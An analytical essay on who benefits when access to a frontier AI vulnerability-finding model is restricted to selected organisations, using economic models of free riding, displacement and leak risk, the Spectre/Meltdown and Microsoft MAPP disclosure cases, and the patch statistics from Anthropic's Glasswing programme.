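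An invented example shows how much free riding can reduce security. Suppose P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so each additional unit of effort helps less than the one before, and effort costs everyone 1 per unit. A secure system is worth 8 to a bank and 2 to a clinic.

In the total-effort case, the bank keeps working until another unit of effort is worth only what it costs, which happens when 8e^(−F) = 1. The system then has an 87.5% probability of being secure. The clinic would have stopped at 50% if acting alone, so it does nothing and relies on the bank. If they had maximised their joint benefit of 10, they would have reached 90%. The loss is small with one clinic, but it grows with the number of beneficiaries. With 100 clinics, the joint benefit is 208 and the best level of security is 99.5%, but the bank still stops at 87.5% because it ignores what security is worth to the clinics.

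The weakest-link case is worse for this pair. The clinic stops at 50%, and the bank has no reason to do more because its extra effort would be wasted. Raising both to the best joint level, 80%, would increase the value of security to the bank by 2.4 and require about 1.8 in additional effort from the two of them, so the bank would gain even if it paid for the clinic's share. This gives a large company a self-interested reason to help protect a small supplier.

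In the best-shot case, the bank again does all the work and counts only its own benefit. The bank may also be the wrong organisation to do the work. It would be best for society if whoever could find the flaw with the least effort looked for it, but that person might be a hobbyist like Max Justicz, who gains little personally when thousands of Ubuntu servers become safer. Bug bounties, which are payments for valid reports, give such people a reason to search. Restricted access makes searching easier only for insiders, so it may shift the work towards them even where an outsider knows the code better.

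Real systems mix the three cases. Different searchers usually find different flaws, so the success of a search of the whole Linux kernel depends mostly on total effort. But once the maintainers have published a patch, each organisation's safety depends on its own least secure machine. Equifax patched most of its applications, but intruders stole its data through the one it missed. Varian also shows that when costs differ, adding participants tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. More searchers therefore help a bug hunt, but more suppliers on a company's network give an intruder more chances to find a careless one.

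Insiders can also free ride on one another. Many large technology companies use the video library FFmpeg, and each could leave checking it to another. In Varian's model, free riding can get worse when one organisation moves first and the other can see what it did. If the two value security about equally, the first can do nothing, knowing that the second will then find the work worthwhile. A developer can avoid this by assigning shared projects to particular members or scanning them itself.

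The remedies differ too. In the total-effort case, a court could make the organisation that can reduce the risk most cheaply, perhaps the software vendor, pay for everyone's losses after a failure. That organisation would then consider the full benefit of its work. Varian finds that such strict liability isn't enough in the weakest-link case, where several organisations have to make an effort at once. That case requires a standard of care, such as a deadline for installing patches, with liability for those who fall short.

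When somebody else starts working harder, people can move their effort elsewhere instead of free riding. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed 7,237 researchers who had found at least one flaw published in 2024. None of them worked for a Glasswing firm or had access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than a researcher with no such history, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and was no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

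This form of spillover doesn't depend on anyone installing an insider's patch, because skilled people paid more attention to software that no insider examined. The evidence is only suggestive. Part of the fall may continue a drift that began in 2025, and the result is based on a small number of vendors. Mosk also counts the flaws that researchers reported, which is only a rough measure of where they spent their time.

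### When one organisation's protection depends on another's

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described a different problem in 2003, which they called interdependent security. In one of their examples, an airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline. In computing, an intruder who breaks into a payroll company may be able to reach its clients' networks through the connections between them.

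Suppose two connected firms each decide whether to spend c on protection. An unprotected firm suffers a direct break-in with probability p, and an unprotected partner passes an intruder on with probability q. Either event costs the victim L, and a firm can suffer the loss only once. If the partner is protected, protection is worth buying when c is less than pL. If the partner is unprotected, the firm might lose L even if it buys protection, so protection is worth buying only when c is less than pL(1 − q).

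For example, let L be $1 million, p 10% and q 30%. A firm will pay up to $100,000 for protection if its partner is protected, but only $70,000 if it isn't. If protection costs $80,000, the firms may both buy it or both go without, and in either case neither gains by changing its decision alone.

Here an insider's work gives outsiders more reason to protect themselves, because their own spending is less likely to be wasted. In the total-effort case it gives them less reason, which encourages free riding. If a large cloud provider uses Mythos to close the routes from its systems into customers' networks, some customers may find it worthwhile to secure their own networks.

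The effect also works in reverse. An insider connected to hundreds of poorly protected suppliers gets less from its own repairs, and may decide some aren't worth the cost.

### Whether attackers move on to outsiders

Protection can also harm outsiders by sending attackers to them, which is more likely when attackers can tell who is protected. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) studied LoJack, a radio transmitter that owners hide in a car so that police can find it after a theft. Thieves can't tell which cars have one. They found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack was available, without an appreciable change in other crimes. Because every car became riskier to steal, owners without the device benefited too, and those who bought it received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

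A visible device such as a steering-wheel lock works differently, since a thief can see it and choose another car. Much of computer security looks more like the steering-wheel lock. An attacker can often find out over the internet which version of a program a server is running, or can try the exploit and see whether it works. Monitoring is better hidden, but an intruder it catches usually loses access to one network, while a car thief may go to prison. Fear of hidden defences therefore probably protects outsiders less in computing than it did in car theft.

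Displacement also depends on attackers having a reason to choose between victims. A program that attacks every vulnerable server on the internet would attack the outsider anyway, so an insider's patch doesn't divert any attacks to the outsider. Displacement matters more when attackers have limited time, and according to Murphy and Stone there have been more vulnerable organisations than skilled criminals could attack. A gang that tries for three weeks to break into one hospital and fails has three weeks less for others, but if it recognises a hard target on the first day, it can use nearly all of that time elsewhere. As AI replaces skilled labour, attackers will have less need to choose, so displacement would matter less, although outsiders could still face more attacks overall.

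Varian models the contest between a single attacker and defender. The defender pays c for each unit of effort and gains v if the system holds, while the attacker pays d and gains w if it fails. If c/v is less than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If c/v is greater, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps trying.

When AI makes attacks cheaper, d falls, and attackers may target a clinic they used to leave alone. An insider whose own costs fall just as far can stay ahead of them, but the clinic can't because its costs haven't changed.

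There is little direct evidence about displacement since April 2026. Mosk found that Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. That number did not change significantly relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not members at the launch. It should have fallen if attackers had switched from the members' software to the comparison firms' software.

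This counts against a large shift between software vendors in the first weeks, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. It is much weaker evidence about displacement between the organisations that use the software. If criminals turned from a well-protected bank to a small clinic and both ran Windows, they could exploit the same Microsoft flaw at either, and Mosk's figures would look the same.

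### A seller who warns its subscribers first

The closest economic model to restricted access comes from Kannan and Telang's *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (2005). It compares two ways of sharing information about software flaws. Companies such as iDefense bought the information from researchers and passed it to paying subscribers. The Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) collected reports from volunteers and warned everybody for free, after giving the vendor time to prepare a patch.

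In one model, a well-meaning researcher and a hacker both search for the same flaw. A seller offers warnings about it by subscription and sets the fee that brings in the most profit. At that fee, only the third of users with the most to lose in an attack subscribe. A clinic that would lose less than a bank goes without, even though sending it a warning would cost almost nothing.

Let a be the probability that the researcher would find the flaw during the software's life, and b the probability that the hacker would. The risk of attack then depends on who learns of the flaw and when:

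- A subscriber suffers an attack only if the hacker finds the flaw first, which has a probability of b(1 − a/2).
- If the seller keeps the flaw secret from everyone else, a non-subscriber suffers an attack whenever the hacker finds it, even if the researcher found it earlier. The probability is b.
- If the seller leaks the flaw after warning its subscribers, a non-subscriber suffers an attack if either of them finds it. The probability is a + b − ab.

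Under free disclosure, everyone's risk follows the same formula as a subscriber's, b(1 − a/2), but with different values of a and b. Paying the researcher raises a. It also lowers b, because a hacker who expects to lose the race puts in less effort. The lower b helps non-subscribers, who otherwise get nothing from the seller.

Whether it helps them enough depends on how many flaws people would have reported for free. Kannan and Telang represent this with γ, the probability that each side finds the flaw without effort. With the other values from their graphs, their formulas give the following risks of attack.

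| | γ = 0 | γ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with free disclosure | 42% | 52% |
| Subscribers, if the seller keeps the secret | 37% | 49% |
| Non-subscribers, if the seller keeps the secret | 39% | 56% |
| Subscribers, if the seller leaks | 22% | 34% |
| Non-subscribers, if the seller leaks | 69% | 80% |

When nobody reports flaws for free, non-subscribers do slightly better with a discreet seller than with free disclosure, because the hacker tries less hard. Once γ passes about 8%, they do worse, because the seller is then mostly taking warnings that would have reached everyone and giving them only to subscribers. If the seller leaks, non-subscribers are much worse off in both columns. A profit-seeking seller has a reason to leak, since it can charge more for subscriptions when non-subscribers face greater danger.

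Kannan and Telang conclude that the best arrangement is a publicly funded body that pays researchers and warns everyone. For shared code, Glasswing is closer to this than to iDefense's subscriber model. Anthropic pays for much of the search with its credits, and most of the early members maintain or contribute to software, so they can publish a patch instead of protecting only themselves. The subscriber model better describes security products, because a vendor with access may protect only its own customers.

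The leak case also matters for outsiders who are slow to install updates, even if Anthropic and its partners keep every secret they should. A published patch has much the same effect as a leak on a hospital that hasn't installed it, because attackers can study the patch. Under free disclosure, the model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone who receives a warning can act on it.

### Staged release in two models from 2026

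Two papers from July 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI models themselves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an AI developer decides when a defender and an attacker each get its new model. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. The probability that each step succeeds depends on which AI model that side has.

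Giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off, because the defender has more steps to complete. Giving the defender the model first does help, because the outcome depends on the difference in capability between the two sides. Landolt and colleagues found that early release to the defender was best for both the defender and the developer across the range of probabilities they considered, but those probabilities were estimated by a panel of language models, which is a weaker basis than measurements of real attacks.

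The model has only one defender, so it can't represent a conflict between insiders and outsiders. Outsiders appear only as the share of users who haven't yet installed the patch. The damage from an exploit is proportional to that share, which falls steadily to zero after the patch comes out. If an organisation has equipment that nobody can update, its unpatched share would never reach zero.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) comes closer to the outsiders' problem by asking how soon each group would find a substitute for a model it can't use. A government hacking group might steal the model or use a foreign one, while a small hospital has fewer options. In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-equipped attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders wait about 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders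 would have one. In this scenario, restriction would delay the defenders more than the attackers it was mainly meant to stop.

Whether the developer should release the model to everyone still depends on how much the defenders who gain the capability would achieve and how much harm the opportunistic attackers who gain it would do. Under the same assumptions, immediate release would raise the share of ordinary defenders with the capability after one year by 50 percentage points and the share of well-equipped attackers by 39. It would raise the share of opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get it, by nearly 100. Each of the four release policies that Commey compares, from controlled access to release with few restrictions, is best for some values of the inputs.

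Commey also says that a defenders-first period is useful only if the chosen defenders finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the defenders take six months on average and attackers take 1.05 years, the chance of this is 52% with a six-month period and 64% with a twelve-month one. These figures assume, as Commey does, that each group's chance of succeeding in the next month stays the same however long it has already been trying. The longer period makes the defenders more likely to finish in time, but everyone else has to wait another six months for the model.

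### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers combines shared repairs, late installation and displacement. Suppose 60% of the routes by which attackers could break into an organisation run through shared code, such as Windows or Linux, and 40% through its own code and settings. Insiders use the model to repair half the flaws in each. Outsiders install the patches for those shared flaws soon enough to remove 70% of their exposure to them, but get no help with their own code.

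If risk is proportional to the number of open routes, the insiders' risk falls by 50%. The outsiders' risk falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. Outsiders therefore become safer even without access, although their risk falls by less than half as much as the insiders' risk.

Displacement could cancel this gain. The outsiders' risk per attack is now 79% of what it was, so they are worse off if attacks on them rise by more than about 27% (1/0.79 − 1). The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

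| Assumption | Fall in insiders' risk | Fall in outsiders' risk before displacement | Rise in attacks that cancels outsiders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | 21% | 27% |
| 30% of routes run through shared code | 50% | 10.5% | 12% |
| 80% of routes run through shared code | 50% | 28% | 39% |
| Outsiders remove 40% of exposure in time | 50% | 12% | 14% |
| Outsiders remove 90% of exposure in time | 50% | 27% | 37% |
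| Insiders repair 20% of flaws | 20% | 8.4% | 9% |
| Insiders repair 80% of flaws | 80% | 33.6% | 51% |

The 40% figure for timely installation isn't especially low. In the British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone also point out that many users of products from companies like Apple and Google run enough software of their own to need separate investment, so they would be closer to the row with 30% shared code.

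The insiders' repairs stop half of the attacks on them. If every stopped attack went to an outsider instead, attacks on outsiders would rise by 27% only if insiders had previously received about 35% of all attacks. If only half of the stopped attacks moved to outsiders, the insiders' share would have to have been just over half. Shares that large seem unlikely for ordinary crime, since Glasswing had about 200 members in June, but less unlikely for government hackers who concentrate on large technology companies.

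However, two of the assumptions make the result look too favorable. One is that publishing a patch does no harm to those who install it late. In the original example, flaws that outsiders patch too late account for 9% of their original risk. If attackers study the patches and those flaws become twice as dangerous, the outsiders' gain falls from 21% to 12%. Outsiders who remove only 40% of their exposure in time are worse off once the remaining flaws become about 1.7 times as dangerous, even with no displacement.

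The other assumption is that closing half of the routes halves the risk. This doesn't hold for an attacker who tries every route, because only one has to work. If an organisation has ten routes, each with a 20% chance of working, such an attacker gets in 89% of the time. With five routes left, the attacker still gets in 67% of the time, so the insider's risk has fallen by only a quarter. The outsider, with 7.9 routes left on average, is about 7% safer, and a rise in attacks of about 8% would cancel that. The original example therefore fits attackers who try one method and move on better than it fits patient ones.

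The average of 70% can also hide large differences between outsiders. For example, 70% of them might install every patch in time and the other 30% none. The first group's risk would then fall by 30%, and attacks on it would have to rise by 43% to cancel the gain. The second group would gain nothing from the repairs, so any increase in attacks would leave it worse off.

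## How to divide scarce access

A hospital that can't install patches in time gains little from other people's repairs and may even be harmed by them. The developer could give the hospital access to the model as well, but many organisations could make the same case, and the developer can't admit them all.

Computing capacity is often the first thing to run short, though such shortages end when new data centres open. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, so each user takes up hardware that could serve far more people with a weaker model. When the White House blocked about 70 new users in April, Anthropic had already signed deals for more capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but The Decoder reported that this capacity would take time to come online.

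Vetting takes staff, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of defenders to need such tools. If a reviewer needs two working days to check an organisation properly, one reviewer could check about 110 a year and would need more than 1,800 years to check 200,000. A developer can hire more reviewers or automate the checks, but quicker checks let through more applicants who should be refused.

The remaining limit is the risk that a user misuses the model, leaks its findings or lets somebody steal an account. More money or hardware doesn't remove this risk, so a developer might turn away an applicant it has the capacity to serve.

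### One place and three applicants

Suppose three organisations want the one remaining place. A browser maker has 500 million users and 200 security engineers. A regional hospital group treats a million patients, employs two security staff and buys nearly all its software. The central bank of a poor country runs the payment system that 20 million people depend on, with a security team of five and some old code that no outsider has examined.

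| Rule | Who gets the place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most people protected | Browser maker | 500 million people run its code |
| Worst-off first | Hospital group or central bank | Depends on what "worst off" means |
| Greatest ability to use it | Browser maker | Its engineers can start at once |
| Payment | Browser maker | It can outbid the others |
| Lottery | Any of them | Each has a one in three chance |
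| Reciprocity among allies | Browser maker, if its country is an ally | It has expertise and findings to share |

Counting the people protected is close to the test Anthropic gave for Glasswing members. But the count should include only the protection a place in the program adds. Anthropic and OpenAI have both searched Firefox for flaws, so a browser's users may get many of the repairs anyway, while nobody else is likely to examine the central bank's payment code. Harms also differ in kind, so the number of people alone doesn't settle how to weigh a slightly lower risk of a stolen password for 500 million people against a much lower risk of a cancelled operation for a million.

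Putting the worst-off first takes account of how severe the harm would be, but someone has to decide who the worst-off are. The central bank serves the poorest people, while the hospital's patients are closest to physical harm. The organization chosen may also be unable to use its access. Two people who already struggle to keep up with updates will probably fix few of several hundred new flaws. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want such operators to have tools that show which flaws matter and what to do about those they can't patch.

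Choosing applicants by ability avoids this waste and works well when the head start is short. But the most capable applicants are usually already the best protected, so choosing them widens the gap between them and everyone else. The wider gap is easier to accept if they use the model on code that other people run.

An auction would raise money for more computing capacity, but bidders count only their own gain. The bank in the earlier example ignored what security was worth to 100 clinics. A volunteer project whose code runs on a billion devices might bid nothing. The developer would also still have to vet the winner, because a well-funded criminal might bid a lot.

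A lottery looks like an absurd way to fill this place, since the browser maker would miss out two times out of three. It makes more sense near the cut-off, where a developer may have hundreds of similar applicants and no good way to rank them. Applicants can't improve their chances in a lottery by lobbying. A lottery would also produce better evidence than a hand-picked list, because researchers could compare winners and losers who differed only by chance.

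Reciprocity favors applicants who can give something back, as Britain did through its testing institute. Allies who expect to share again also have a reason to keep secrets. But the central bank's country may have little to offer a larger power, and what it does have, such as a good site for a military base, is unrelated to how badly its payment system needs protection. Poorer applicants would do better if they could offer information about attacks on their own networks in exchange for access, since a hospital or central bank can supply that too.

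The browser maker comes first under four of the six rules if its country is an ally. The choice of rule therefore matters less for the first few places than for the later ones. The number of later places should depend on the risk that each new user adds.

### How much risk one more user adds

A developer should admit another user as long as the benefit that user adds exceeds the added chance of a leak multiplied by the harm a leak would cause. A leak here means that hostile people get the capability through a user, for instance by stealing an account. Both the benefit and the harm should include effects on outsiders.

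Suppose each user has a probability p of causing a leak in a given year, independently of the others. With n users, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Adding one more user raises that chance by p(1 − p)^n, because the new user changes the outcome only if none of the others leaks. If p is 0.1%, the chance of a leak within the year is about 5% with 50 users, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000.

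Each new user adds less risk as the group grows. The 51st adds 0.095 percentage points and the 2,001st adds only 0.014. Suppose a leak costs $1 billion, each of 50 maintainers of shared software adds $10 million of benefit a year, and every other user adds $400,000. The table shows the results for these invented figures, in millions of dollars a year.

| Users | Chance of a leak | Expected cost added by one more user | Total benefit | Expected cost of a leak | Net benefit |
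|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.95 | 500 | 49 | 451 |
| 200 | 18% | 0.82 | 560 | 181 | 379 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 880 | 632 | 248 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 0.14 | 1,280 | 865 | 415 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,480 | 993 | 1,487 |

The 51st user adds $400,000 of benefit and about $950,000 of expected cost, so a developer that considered applicants one at a time would stop at 50. But after about 920 users, each new one adds more benefit than expected cost, and only above about 2,130 users is the total net benefit higher than it would be with 50. The developer should therefore admit everyone if 5,000 suitable organisations want access, but only 50 if 1,500 do.

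So the same arithmetic can support Anthropic's April 2026 list or something much wider than OpenAI's programme. The result depends on how many useful applicants there are and how much each would contribute, and nobody has good estimates of either.

### Where the assumptions fail

The argument for a very wide programme assumes that another user adds little harm once a leak is nearly certain. This is roughly true only of things that need to leak just once, such as a model's weights. Users of Mythos or Daybreak have accounts instead. The developer can close an account that a user loses control of, but each misused account does its own damage. If each leak in the example cost another $1 billion, every new user would add $1 million of expected cost, however many there already were, and the developer should stop at 50.

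With the same p of 0.1%, the first leak would take about 20 years on average with 50 users, five years with 200 and six months with 2,000. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months, so most leaks from a short list would come too late to matter much. A leak from a list of 2,000 would probably shorten defenders' head start.

Hundreds of users may rely on the same login provider, so one break-in there could expose them all. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that a leak could also come from the developer's own systems or its contractors, and unauthorised people have reportedly gained access to restricted models already. Denying a hospital access does not stop attackers who can get the model from the developer.

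Users also carry different risks. Fifty careless users who each have a 1% chance of causing a leak within a year are about as dangerous as 500 careful users at 0.1%, since the chance of at least one leak is about 40% in both cases. If the hospital group is careless, admitting it to the list of 50 would add $9.5 million of expected cost, nearly the value of admitting a maintainer of shared software in the example. The group might therefore help its application more by using better passwords and a hardware key than by describing its patients' needs.

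### Spectre and Meltdown

Companies had to decide whom to trust with knowledge of security flaws long before language models could find them. The largest such case began in June 2017, when researchers privately reported the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown, which affected most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will run next and carries them out in advance. This leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast area of memory, and an attacker can use them to work out what other programs hold in memory, such as passwords and encryption keys. Cloud customers were especially exposed because they share machines with strangers.

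The companies involved kept the Meltdown and Spectre flaws secret for about six months while they prepared fixes. They planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but had to do so on 3 January because outsiders had noticed operating system developers preparing unusual patches (SecurityWeek, *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*).

Intel, AMD and Arm knew early because the flaws were in their processor designs. Google knew because one of its researchers had found them. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* lists Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba among the others told in advance. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018), a senator later said that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei had also received a warning.

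The US Department of Homeland Security learned of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws from the news on 3 January, and the White House's top cybersecurity official said the National Security Agency hadn't known either. IBM was the only company to tell senators that it had contacted the government before publication, although Arm's marketing chief testified that Arm had too, but only after telling the manufacturers that use its designs. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) says Arm told some of those manufacturers within ten days of learning about the flaws.

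Intel gave different reasons for not telling the US government about the flaws. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had planned to do so but the news came out too early. *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public* (Nellis 2018) reports that the company told lawmakers it saw no need, because hackers had not exploited the flaws. Both may be true, but neither explains why Intel told Alibaba before the Department of Homeland Security. The most likely reason is that Intel first told large customers who could help fix the problem.

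Smaller cloud companies had no warning of Meltdown and Spectre. DigitalOcean, Linode, OVH, Packet, Scaleway and Vultr set up a shared chat channel to pool what little they knew, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. Digital Journal reports that more than 25 second-tier providers eventually shared information this way. Amazon joined later. The volunteers who write the BSD operating systems learned of the flaws about eleven days before publication, around Christmas, according to one of them in *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018).

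Microsoft, Google and Amazon could say almost at once that their cloud customers were largely protected, while DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, complained that others "had a six-month head start". An engineer at Divio, another small provider, said her company had kept its customers' sites up by making them read-only. Insiders' customers therefore gained most, and customers could not know beforehand which companies were insiders. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the news site LWN, worried that selective warnings would put smaller cloud companies at a competitive disadvantage.

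Outsiders did benefit from the insiders' work. Linux developers wrote the main Meltdown fix in the open, so anyone could use it. But this also helped give the secret away, because people noticed that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, had accepted a change that made Linux slower. Developers wrote the Spectre fixes in secret, and Corbet said that some of those fixes did not fix what they were supposed to.

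The secrecy still had benefits. Kees Cook, a Google engineer who worked on the fixes, noted that if the news had broken in July 2017, everyone would have waited months for any protection. Others doubted that the secrecy kept out the most dangerous attackers. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, thought that governments had probably learned of the flaws by monitoring the insiders' communications, and a former NSA employee called it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners. Researchers found no evidence that anyone misused the information. But if these suspicions are right, some intelligence services knew about the flaws before small providers did.

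Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, described a less extreme policy, the usual practice of the CERT Coordination Center, whose free warnings Kannan and Telang had modelled. A coordinator first tells those who can make the fix, then companies that build on their products and, in rare cases, major service providers and the bodies that protect critical infrastructure. This is a version of choosing by ability, and it would put the browser maker ahead of the hospital group and the central bank. Manion called fairness "desirable but difficult to achieve" because a coordinator nearly always misses somebody. He thought the companies had handled Spectre and Meltdown reasonably well but worried too much about early publication.

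His centre normally tells more organisations and keeps the secret for less time. Telling 200 users for three months carries the same calculated 5% risk of a leak as telling 50 users for a year, so a coordinator can include more users without adding risk by shortening the period of secrecy. That period still has to be long enough for repairs. Three months would have been too short for Spectre, because the insiders barely finished their repairs in six.

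The choice of governments is harder. Companies told Congress little that would help in choosing between governments, and Manion, speaking to senators, asked which ones a company should warn. Microsoft already gave some governments five days' notice of flaws, but Spectre and Meltdown became public six days early, before that notice was due. Practice improved when researchers found new variants in 2018 and several companies told the US government more than a month before publication, but this did not help the central bank of a poor country.

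### Microsoft's advance warnings

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has told security companies about flaws shortly before Microsoft publishes the patches, and the companies use the time to write rules that block attacks. Microsoft's *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) says that this can give customers more time to decide how to install a patch. A hospital that patches slowly may therefore benefit more than a company that patches within hours, but only if the hospital buys a product from one of these security companies.

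In March 2012, code for attacking a newly patched Windows flaw became public. The researcher who found the flaw had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative, which rewards people for reporting flaws. The Initiative denied leaking the code. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's own security team, so the leak must have come from material that Microsoft had shared. In May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had removed Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese member, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft also tightened its controls.

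The case from 2025 is less certain. At a conference in May, a researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025) reports that MAPP members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative thought a leak by a member was the most likely explanation. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China later broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

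The dates are consistent with a leak but don't prove one. The attackers might have found the flaws themselves, and Microsoft's first patch didn't fully fix the problem, which gave them another way in. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) quotes a company spokesman as saying there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Microsoft had also suspected at least two Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers in 2021, before another worldwide hacking campaign.

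A 2021 Chinese law requires companies to report any flaw they find to the government within 48 hours. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped giving members in countries with such laws any code that demonstrates a flaw. They would receive only a general description, at the same time as the patch.

Microsoft's rules in July 2026 are slightly more generous. These members now get general information six hours before a patch. Others can get details 24 hours or five days ahead, depending on their record, and Microsoft invites a few trusted members to help test its guidance. A company can join only if it writes its own protections for Microsoft customers, shows that it can keep secrets, and doesn't sell attack tools. It must also report back 10 and 30 days after each release. Access therefore depends on both ability and a commercial form of reciprocity.

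Microsoft kept its Chinese members and still listed Alibaba and Baidu as partners in June 2026. Keeping them is defensible because they protect Microsoft customers too. Giving them less information, and giving it later, limits what a leak could reveal while preserving some of the benefit. The restriction also applies to any country with a similar law and appears in published rules, which makes it easier to contest than Annex A was. But customers in China who did nothing wrong now get protection later than others do.

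MAPP also allows a rough check on the assumed leak rate of 0.1% a year. Red Hot Cyber (2025) puts the programme at about 100 partners after 17 years. If membership was always that size, it adds up to 1,700 years of membership. The one confirmed leak gives a rate of about 0.06% per member per year. Adding two suspected members from 2021 and one from 2025 raises it to 0.24%. A programme of 200 users would have an 11% chance of a leak each year at the lower rate and a 38% chance at the higher rate.

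The estimate leaves out leaks that nobody noticed, and a warning about one flaw is far less useful to an attacker than an account with Mythos. Manion reported a better record, with a few leaks in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. In MAPP, the known and suspected leaks all point to Chinese companies, which made up perhaps an eighth of the members, though investigators may have looked hardest at them. If the suspicions are correct, Microsoft would have prevented far more leaks by limiting what those companies received than by removing half the members at random.

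## How far the repairs have travelled

A regional hospital gains from the insiders' work only if the repairs reach its machines, however well the developer chooses them. For its scans of open-source software, Anthropic publishes counts for every stage from finding a flaw to patching it, but it doesn't publish how many people install the patch.

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which produced 23,019 findings. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Of the 1,752 that reviewers had checked, 1,587 were real. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

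Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many maintainers were still within the 90 days they usually get, Anthropic could miss patches that came without a public notice, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle.

The first reason had become much weaker by November. The table below covers flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November ones come from Anthropic's latest update (2026).

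| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Patches as a share of findings | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Even if all 629 patches were for flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, nearly a thousand of those early reports had led to no known patch more than five months later. Some may have been duplicates that Anthropic has since removed from its count, but the 90-day window can't explain the rest.

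### Why the published rates differ

Most news coverage in November used 217, a much lower figure than 629. It is the number of findings marked as fixed on 2 November in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers findings that the company has reported or plans to report. That is about 4% of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received. The share of all 37,966 findings is only 0.6%, which makes Glasswing look like a near-total failure because it counts flaws that maintainers hadn't been told about and so couldn't patch.

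The count of 217 is also too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the ledger with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers have patched 629 flaws, including the 217. The ledger gives a flaw's details only after its disclosure window closes, so it may still list some recently patched flaws as reported. The best estimate is therefore that 12% of reports have led to a patch.

Many findings never reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had told maintainers about only 1,862 of the findings it sent for review. Some of the others were already known, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of the rest. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an outside check. Findings are therefore waiting both at Anthropic and at the projects.

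### VulnCheck's criticism

The harshest assessment comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and which of them attackers use. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises Anthropic for adding nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. That comparison relies on the ledger. The dashboard, however, showed 421 patches in September, as Garrity noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and 208 more by November.

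In Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the roughly 1,650 duplicates are not, as Garrity also argues, a sign that other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic sat on them. They are a reason to distrust the total of 37,966 findings. Duplicates make up about 23% of the 7,349 findings in the ledger, and if the rest are similar, several thousand more will turn out to be repeats. The 419 withdrawals are harder to interpret, because Anthropic withdraws an entry both when it retracts the finding and when an edit gives the finding a new hash.

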